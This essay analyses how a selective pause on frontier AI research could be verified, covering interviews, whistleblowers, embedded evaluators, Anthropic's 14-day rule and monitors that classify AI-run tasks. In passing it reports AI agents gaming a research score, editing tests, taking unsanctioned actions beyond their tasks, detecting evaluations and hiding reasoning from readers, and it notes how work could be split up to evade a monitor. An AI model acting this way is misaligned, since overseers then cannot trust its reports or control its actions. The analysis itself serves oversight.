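### How many people to watch

Inspectors who cannot find every small cluster could try to track the people able to use one. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups. For the leading AI companies, they added up the contributors credited on six major models and got 2,708, which they raised to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such list. They think a much smaller group, in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development.

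The last column below shows the staff needed to interview everyone once a year, if each pair of interviewers saw two people a day for 200 days.

| Group | Estimated size | Pairs of interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | 1 or 2 |
| Technical staff of the leading AI companies | 5,000 | 13 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 175 |
| Employees of the main AI chip companies | 1 million | 2,500 |
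| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Up to tens of millions | 25,000 for every 10 million |

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of how many people have the relevant skills. A government could interview that many people, though it would struggle to find interviewers who understood the answers. Interviewing everyone who could learn the skills during a long pause would be impractical. The estimates also assume that people do most of the research, which may soon stop being true.

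Article IX of the treaty sets up the supervision. A domestic agency in each country would get to know researchers who work near the restricted subjects, explain the rules to them and punish violations. The treaty's Research Controls division would design the international checks. These could include interviews by American and Chinese officials, with the researcher's own government watching for misconduct, and records of where people with the relevant experience work. The United States and China could also place permanent auditors in selected organisations, including former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to tell from restricted research.

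Scher and colleagues take the idea of tracking employment from the International Science and Technology Center, which was set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. The center paid them for this work, and the same approach might suit AI researchers whose projects a pause had made illegal. Alignment research would be an obvious alternative for them.

### Finding secret projects

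Scher's paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking a research ban. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities and five at the use of known chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Scher puts whistleblowers at the top of the first group. A member of a research team can say which method the team is developing and why, which satellites can't show. His model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A secret government laboratory would pay no penalty, so other countries would have to fund the reward. Article X of the treaty also promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families, forbids retaliation and cancels any confidentiality agreement that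 would stop them from reporting.

The chance that somebody reports a project rises quickly with its size. If each of n people has an independent probability p of reporting it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for t years is

(1 − p)^(n × t)

If each person has a 2% chance per year of exposing a secret project, a project of 50 people has about a 5% chance of staying secret for three years, while a project of 5 people has about a 74% chance. But the project's leaders would choose people they trusted, and a government could threaten the staff's families. Whistleblowing would therefore work best against companies and large projects, and worst against a few committed people or a well-guarded state laboratory.

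A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain a potential whistleblower's position can be. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A pause law would need to specify clearly which confidential information an employee may give an inspector, because cautious people will otherwise say nothing.

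Interviews reach people who would never come forward on their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. A knowledgeable interviewer could ask what someone had worked on since the ban began, then compare the answer with what colleagues said. Scher also suggests research into lie detection, but he acknowledges that research has not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, so an odd result could at most justify a closer look.

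Intelligence agencies could look for unexplained chip rentals or hiring, and police could run sting operations against people willing to join or supply an illegal project. If they found enough evidence, an international judge might approve a search. Researchers usually keep records of their experiments, so a search could reveal what they were studying. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice anywhere in a member country, but no member has ever asked for one. Governments may be just as reluctant to accuse one another over an AI laboratory.

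### Inside declared laboratories

Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek cannot hide their existence, so inspectors could work there openly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who stayed in an AI laboratory for months would learn who worked on what and could ask why a team needed a particular experiment. This would be much harder for inspectors who visited once a year.

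An AI auditor would have to judge unfamiliar ideas, whereas a nuclear inspector checks that a known machine is running safely. The auditor would therefore need to be nearly as expert as the researchers being audited. Under Article IX, the auditors would also come from the United States and China, so American companies would show their methods to Chinese officials, and Chinese companies would show theirs to American officials. If the auditors took those methods home, the inspections would spread the knowledge that the pause was meant to contain.

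Scher ranks automated code review highest among the mechanisms for declared organisations, partly because it could reduce this problem. An AI system would read all of a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what mattered for compliance. Human inspectors would see the details only when the system raised an alarm. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security holes.

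The inspectors would have to be sure that the review covered everything and that the laboratory had not tampered with it. They would also have to trust the reviewing system, which might be fooled or might itself work against the inspection. Even a reliable reviewer would judge research mainly by its method. It could recognise a new optimiser without the programmer's help, but if it found a new way of training on feedback, it could not tell from the code alone whether the team wanted an honest model or a more profitable one.

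The other checks on declared laboratories are mostly weaker or more intrusive. At least five employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no restricted research was under way, much as American executives must certify their company's accounts. This would be easy to do and would make managers ask questions, but someone determined to cheat would sign anyway. Companies could keep records for inspectors to request, or run monitoring software on work computers. Researchers in the riskiest jobs could work in secure rooms without personal devices. If laboratories also had to register their plans and submit work for review before publication, inspectors could compare those documents with the laboratories' behaviour.

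Outside testers could also look for unexplained improvements in a laboratory's models. Such an improvement would suggest that some input had changed, but it would not show which research was responsible. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the results less reliable.

### Reviewing training runs

Someone who found a better method using a small secret cluster would probably want to use it in a large training run, and most of the chips for that would be in monitored data centres. Scher therefore proposes that anyone training a model there submit the code, and that inspectors check it for methods unknown when the ban began. An unfamiliar and useful method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research, possibly elsewhere.

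This is the mechanism that benefits most if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, because a method that helps only in a huge run would have to pass the inspectors. It would not catch a method that worked well enough on secret chips. Legitimate alignment methods would also be new, so the inspectors would need a list of approved ones, such as the treaty's whitelist, to avoid treating every improvement in safety training as evidence of illegal research.

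Training data are harder to check. Inspectors would have to confirm that the data they saw were the data the developer used, and the techniques for doing so are not ready. Inspectors would then have to decide whether a change in the data was an improvement. Scher suggests simpler limits, such as a cap on the amount of machine-written text.

A chip's power draw and memory use also give some indication of what it is doing. Software can use these signals to tell training from inference, and cloud companies use similar tools to catch people mining cryptocurrency without permission. The signals would be useful if a pause banned all training, but much less useful under a selective pause, because an alignment experiment and a capabilities experiment of the same size can look identical from outside.

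| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | Can it tell capabilities work from alignment work? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The subject and purpose of a project | Yes, if the person is honest and understands the rule |
| Resident auditors | Plans, discussions, code and results | Often, but experts may disagree |
| Automated code review | New methods in a laboratory's code | Only where the method itself settles the question |
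| Review of training runs | Unapproved methods in large runs | Only where the method itself settles the question |
| Review of training data | The kind and origin of the data | Sometimes |
| Tests of models | Unexplained gains in ability | No |
| Power and memory use | Training as opposed to inference | No |
| Chip rentals and hiring | The possible existence of a project | No |

The sources that best distinguish alignment research from capabilities research depend on people, who are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. A practical system would probably use software to find new training methods and have auditors assess whether a stated alignment question justified them. The auditors would face the same difficult judgements as a review panel, but with more evidence because they could see the experiments.

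### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to resident auditors at an AI company. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the plan and asked governments to require it of other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon made a similar pledge.

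Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, explains why access during development matters in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to examine mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Those examinations could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. An inspector looking for capabilities research would also have reason to be present during development, because it is hard to tell from a finished model how it was made.

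Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory they do other significant business with. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by mid-October a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had also begun to get the kind of access employees have and would publish its results.

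On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research would put six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR would examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire would analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

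Those materials are much of what a research inspector would want, but critics say the access is too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

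Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose any major removals. Such terms would be harder for a research inspector to work under, since an unpublished training method is the kind of secret a company would want to remove. If a regulator existed, the inspector could report the method to it confidentially.

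These programmes also have a different purpose. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's claims about safety, in particular about models that might covertly subvert it. Nobody has asked evaluators to decide whether a team should work on a more efficient optimiser. The programmes could give a future inspectorate experienced staff and a tested way of working inside a company. But employees might speak less freely to a safety evaluator who could also ban their project, so it would be better for a government to keep the two jobs separate.

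### How much research would continue

Even an imperfect system of inspection would discourage most people. Scher's guess that a criminal ban would leave 1% to 10% of the effort is speculative, as he says himself, and depends on how credible enforcement is. A simple formula shows what it might mean for algorithmic progress. If methods improve threefold a year before the ban and a share e of the effort remains, suppose that

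yearly gain = 3^(e^k)

The exponent k describes how closely progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, follows effort. If k is 1, a tenth of the effort produces a tenth of the progress. If k is 0.5, it produces nearly a third, which could happen if many researchers now duplicate one another's work.

| Effort remaining (e) | k | Yearly gain | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Any | 3.0× | 2.1 years |
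| 10% | 1 | 1.12× | 21 years |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.4× | 6.6 years |
| 1% | 1 | 1.01× | 210 years |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.12× | 21 years |

Nobody knows k, and the results range from under seven years to more than two centuries. A ban would probably help in all of these cases, but in the worst case it would not sustain a pause of several decades unless governments also reduced the number of available chips.

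The formula treats all effort alike, and the remaining researchers might not be typical. If a few hundred people are critical, a government that recruited 30 of them would have far more than 1% of the ability that matters. But they would have few chips and hear little about other researchers' results, so they might achieve less than expected for a group of their size. The calculation also leaves out spillover from permitted alignment research and any work that AI systems do for themselves.

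### Costs to privacy and lawful research

Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The danger depends heavily on the mechanism. A whistleblower channel intrudes on almost nobody, while monitoring software could show officials everything a researcher writes at work, including criticism of them. He suggests automating the analysis so that people see the material only after the software raises an alarm. That protects privacy only if alarms are rare and someone independent decides what the software looks for.

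Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help an authoritarian government, but they think an uncontrolled race is worse because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose shared international control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but someone who doubts that would be accepting a new surveillance system to guard against a danger that may be remote.

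Much of the burden would fall on alignment researchers. The interviews and employment records in Article IX are aimed at people who used to work on restricted subjects or now work near them, which includes anyone who trains models to behave better. An American graduate student studying deception might have to explain the project to Chinese officials, and a Chinese student to American ones. A large company could hire staff to deal with the inspectors, but a university group of four people could lose a noticeable part of its year.

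Governments could limit the damage by matching the checks to what each group can do. A theorist with a laptop might sign an annual statement, a university laboratory might submit its training code to automated review, and only companies with large clusters and frontier models would have on-site auditors. Small groups would then be lightly watched, although Barnett's figures suggest that they could have made many past discoveries. To close that gap, governments would have to monitor thousands of university researchers as closely as they monitor a few companies, though most of those researchers would never break the rule.

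## Exempting safety work when AI systems do the research

Interviews, employment records and resident auditors can help check research that people do. An AI system has no employment record, and its owner can switch it from running an alignment experiment to developing a faster optimiser by changing its instructions, or run copies on both at once. A pause could move human capabilities researchers into alignment, but a model that can do both kinds of work would still be available for capabilities research.

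A rule for AI-run research therefore has to govern how a company uses its models. In one way this is easier than governing people, because computers can record every instruction an AI agent receives and every experiment it runs. The rule could also keep the newest and most capable model away from capabilities research for a set time, a restriction that would make little sense for people. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would try this.

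### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic said in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The figure overstates Claude's share of the research, because much code is routine and somebody still has to decide which experiments to run.

By another Anthropic measure, based on research tasks, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure depends partly on how lenient those ratings were.

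OpenAI claims that its agents put in about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, according to Rodriguez (2026) in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. This doesn't mean that agents do three-quarters of the research, since an agent can spend a day on an idea that an expert would have dismissed in a minute.

The best outside evidence is METR's November report on Anthropic, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* summarises. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly to assist researchers. But it called the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most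 of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

If the old rate of improvement is 1 and the new rate is 2, METR's estimate implies that AI assistance accounts for about 0.8 of the increase, and that the rate would be about 1.2 without it. Limits on AI-run research could therefore already slow a leading company noticeably, though the company would keep more than half of its current pace. These figures don't show how the AI systems' work is divided between alignment and capabilities, which a regulator would need to know before exempting one of them.

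### Anthropic's 14-day rule

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The company's researchers can still use older models for that work, and they can use the new model for alignment, security and other safety work.

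Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his view that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

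Anthropic decides for itself which tasks count as safety work. According to Tech Trenches, the essay says that an evaluator could judge the distinction, but does not say that anyone checks compliance, or records and publishes which jobs used the new model. The programmer who wrote the article compares the rule to the written instructions he gives his coding agents, one of which twice did something he had forbidden in capital letters. He would trust a technical block more. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

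The wording also leaves room for dispute. The 14 days begin when training ends, but a model can be useful for research weeks before then, so the rule would need to cover unfinished versions. The developer must also decide whether a model advances the frontier, and it could avoid the wait by releasing a large improvement as several small ones, none of which seem to qualify.

The hardest word to apply is "aimed", because it makes the rule a purpose test, like the one in the weapons conventions, and many ordinary jobs have more than one purpose. Amodei says that AI companies have for years used models to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. He calls this work "mundane and unremarkable" and contrasts it with a future model that builds its successor without human help. But FlashAttention made such operations more efficient, and better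 data may account for much of algorithmic progress, so a selective pause would have to stop a good deal of this mundane work.

### How much delay a waiting period adds

A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose that research proceeds at speed r₀ with the old model and r₁ with the new one. During a wait of w days the company loses the difference between the two, and it later makes up the loss at the higher speed. The delay from each new model is therefore

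w × (1 − r₀ / r₁)

The table gives the result for Anthropic's rule and for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

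Today's delays probably fall near the top of the table. On METR's figures, removing all AI assistance would cut the pace of improvement from about 2 to 1.2, so a 14-day wait would delay progress by 5.6 days. Losing only the newest model should cause a shorter delay. The delay would grow if AI systems took over more of the research, which is when the rule would matter most.

The effect of a wait also depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its most powerful model, Claude Mythos 5.2, 48 days later, on 9 November. A 14-day wait covers less than a third of that interval. A wait of 60 or 90 days is longer than the interval, so if significant improvements kept arriving at that pace, capabilities researchers would always be unable to use the newest one or two models. Release dates are only a rough guide, because the wait starts when training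 ends and some releases improve an existing model without repeating its pre-training. If only newly pre-trained models counted, the waits would be less frequent and add less delay.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, uses a more detailed model to estimate the delay to two milestones. The first is an AI system as good at AI research as the best people, which would fully automate that research. The second is a system that could automate nearly all white-collar jobs.

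| Measure | Median delay to automated AI research | Median delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians are very uncertain. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The actual proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities".

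Tech Trenches notes that the speed limit has no bill text or sponsor yet, so Congress would have to write most of the details. Amodei suggests that a qualified agency could increase the wait substantially. According to a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile opinion piece, the law would apply to companies at or near the frontier and would probably have narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work. If the exceptions are narrow, companies would have to justify each safety project, whereas Anthropic's own rule exempts the whole field.

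An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. On Lifland's figures, the longer wait would delay the second milestone by 30% to 80% of that lead, though Chinese companies might also slow down because they would have fewer American advances to copy.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Two companies have also halted part of their own training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, apparently the training that prepares models for release, on its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Rodriguez says the company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests, after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it restarted the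 large run.

The pause covered particular training runs but did not forbid anyone at OpenAI to look for better methods. The dates come from the company. According to Rodriguez, the outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, because about half the time Astra could detect that it was being tested. Two extra weeks did not solve that problem.

Anthropic's delay is longer, at least six weeks. The company postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January so it could protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

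Research on methods continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale experiments went on, which Amodei acknowledges will offset some, but by no means all, of the delay. If methods improve threefold a year, they become about 13% more efficient in six weeks, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than the run planned for November. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

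Two other steps come closer to a selective pause. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others are following, including some senior leaders. Anthropic also now assesses how safe a significant algorithmic advance is, and how easy it is to monitor, before using it in training. This rule applies directly to algorithms, but it restricts only their use in training, so researchers can keep discovering new ones.

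Outsiders have little way to confirm the postponement. As Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. The company did mention a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which is some reason to believe the claim. In the same document, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

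Inspectors in the data centres could confirm a halt like this much more easily than a halt to small experiments. Both companies stopped the part that was easiest to verify, but research into better methods, which a selective pause is supposed to stop, continued.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

The case for exempting safety work is stronger if AI systems can do useful alignment research. In April 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment on this. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which imitates people trying to supervise an AI system more capable than they are. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The goal is a training method that lets the strong model do nearly as well as if the labels had been correct:

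share of gap recovered = (result with weak labels − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

Two human researchers spent a week on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and shared their findings. They recovered 97% after five more days.

The success was narrower than it looks from those numbers. Some copies found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and skipped the weak supervisor. The most effective method also gave no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on a larger Claude model with the company's own training system.

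Nearly everything the agents did in this experiment would also serve capabilities research. They invented training methods, tested them and kept the ones that raised a score. If someone replaced that score with accuracy on a programming benchmark, the agents would be doing capabilities research. The result could also be useful for capabilities, since developers have a lot of data with unreliable labels.

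Banning the alignment work would not remove the skills the model already has. The exemption does more harm through the tools people build for the exempt work. To run nine agents on one problem, a company needs software that assigns work, stores results and lets the agents learn from one another's failures. Capabilities teams could use the same software as soon as the waiting period ended.

Automation may also help capabilities research more than alignment. AI agents do best when a program can score each attempt, and METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on well-specified tasks. Many capabilities problems come with a score, such as how well a model predicts text. Some alignment problems have one too, but nobody can reliably score whether a model that behaves well in every test would still behave well when it had the power to do harm. An agent told to raise a poor substitute for that score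 might produce impressive results that don't improve safety.

### When the exempt research speeds up

AI systems could also greatly increase the total amount of alignment research, and with it the capability spillover. The earlier estimate of progress under a selective pause was a factor of 3^f a year, where f is alignment research's share of past progress. If AI systems multiply the output of alignment research by a, and spillover rises in proportion, the yearly gain becomes

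3^(f × a)

The table shows how long methods would then take to become ten times as efficient if all other capabilities research stopped.

| Alignment's share of earlier progress (f) | No increase in alignment research | 3 times as much | 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42 years | 14 years | 4.2 years |
| 20% | 10 years | 3.5 years | 1 year |

Before the pause, a tenfold gain took 2.1 years. In the most extreme case here, capabilities would advance faster during the pause than before it, even though nobody was doing capabilities research. The assumption of proportional spillover may be too pessimistic, because the first few discoveries might use up the easy gains, and a shortage of chips could limit how many experiments the agents ran. But if it holds, a selective pause could not rely on estimates of spillover from when people did the research.

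Faster alignment research is still worth having, because results come sooner and each one produces no more capabilities spillover than before. But the spillover also comes sooner, so the pause provides less calendar time. A government that planned a ten-year pause to negotiate agreements and build inspection systems might find its chip limits out of date after four years.

### Sorting an AI system's tasks

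A company that wanted to enforce the exemption could start by controlling access to the new model. Anthropic already has restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It could keep a newly trained model on such a cluster and admit only jobs attached to a registered safety project. A second AI system could then read each job's instructions, code and output, approve jobs that are clearly safety research and send doubtful ones to a person.

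This monitor could follow the work as it happened. But some of the jobs Anthropic described in November, and other likely ones, show why even complete records might not settle the question.

| Task | Safety purpose | Possible gain in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws in the company's systems | Preventing theft of the model | Little |
| Rewriting outside software in-house | Removing code that an attacker could exploit | Faster training, if the new code is more efficient |
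| Repairing reinforcement learning exercises | Preventing the model from learning to cheat | Better skills, because the model has to solve the problem |
| Improving pre-training data for alignment | Removing examples of bad behaviour | More efficient training, if the new data is also better written |
| Improving a team of alignment agents | Faster alignment research | Faster research of every kind |

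The third task shows how one action can have two effects. Suppose a coding exercise rewards a model for passing tests, and the model learns to edit the tests. An agent that closes this loophole makes the model more honest and also teaches it to program. The monitor could read every line of the fix and find no separate part that only improved capabilities.

Splitting a project into pieces makes classification even harder. An agent asked to make a data-loading program run faster may not know which team will use it, so neither the agent's reasoning nor its code would reveal the project's purpose. The monitor would have to connect the job to the project it was part of. A dishonest manager could request the pieces through several safety projects and assemble them elsewhere.

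Agents also don't always stay within their tasks. Freedom Bunker reports that in late July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions. An agent that begins an exempt task could drift into work that isn't exempt, so approving jobs at the start would not be enough. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning could also miss things. Rodriguez says Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it.

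For mixed tasks, a company could track results instead of judging motives. It could let safety teams use the new model freely during the wait but keep the resulting code, data and methods from capabilities teams until 14 days had passed. This would require reliable access controls and staff who didn't share results informally, but nobody would have to decide what a repaired exercise was for. The method suits a short wait better than a long one. If the law required 90 days, the company might have to train its next model without safety improvements it had already found, or else allow an exception and return to judging individual tasks.

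### Whether to start with a small rule

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control, and six such waits total 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome.

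His total is, if anything, too generous to Anthropic, because he assumes for the sake of argument that capabilities research stops during each wait. If research instead continued with the older model, six waits would delay progress by only 14 days when each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before, or 28 days when each makes it 50% faster.

Lifland is more favourable to waiting periods, which he considers promising. He thinks even the 14-day version has a non-negligible effect, and he would make the legal version longer. But he believes making superintelligent AI safe requires many years of slower development, which the United States could not get without an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate such an agreement. Failing that, it would rather limit the computing power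 companies use for AI research than adopt Amodei's plan of blocking models that lack adequate safeguards.

A limit on research computing power would slow both AI agents and human researchers, and inspectors could enforce it by counting chips. It would also slow alignment research unless that work were exempt. An exemption would give companies a reason to classify experiments as alignment research, so officials would need the same monitor that a waiting period requires.

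Competition explains part of Anthropic's caution. Rodriguez points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If AI systems did all of a rival's research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, the rival might do several months' worth of today's research in that time. A voluntary pause would therefore set a company back further during the period when pausing became more useful. Amodei wants a law mainly because it would remove this disadvantage among American companies.

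The strongest reason to start small is that mistakes do little harm. A 14-day rule delays a wrongly refused alignment project by two weeks, whereas a pause lasting years might prevent it from ever happening. A wrongly approved capabilities task gains at most two weeks. Anthropic can therefore try out definitions and monitors that would be reckless to impose untested on a whole industry. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique.

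That practice would be much more useful to a regulator if Anthropic kept and shared the right records. It could have two groups independently classify the same sample of jobs, as NeurIPS did with papers, and report how often they disagreed. It could also record how many jobs changed purpose after approval and how many exempt results later went into training a more capable model. An embedded evaluator could check the sample without publishing trade secrets. After a few new models, officials would have error rates for at least one company and could use them to decide whether an exemption could remain workable through a 90-day wait or a pause of several years.
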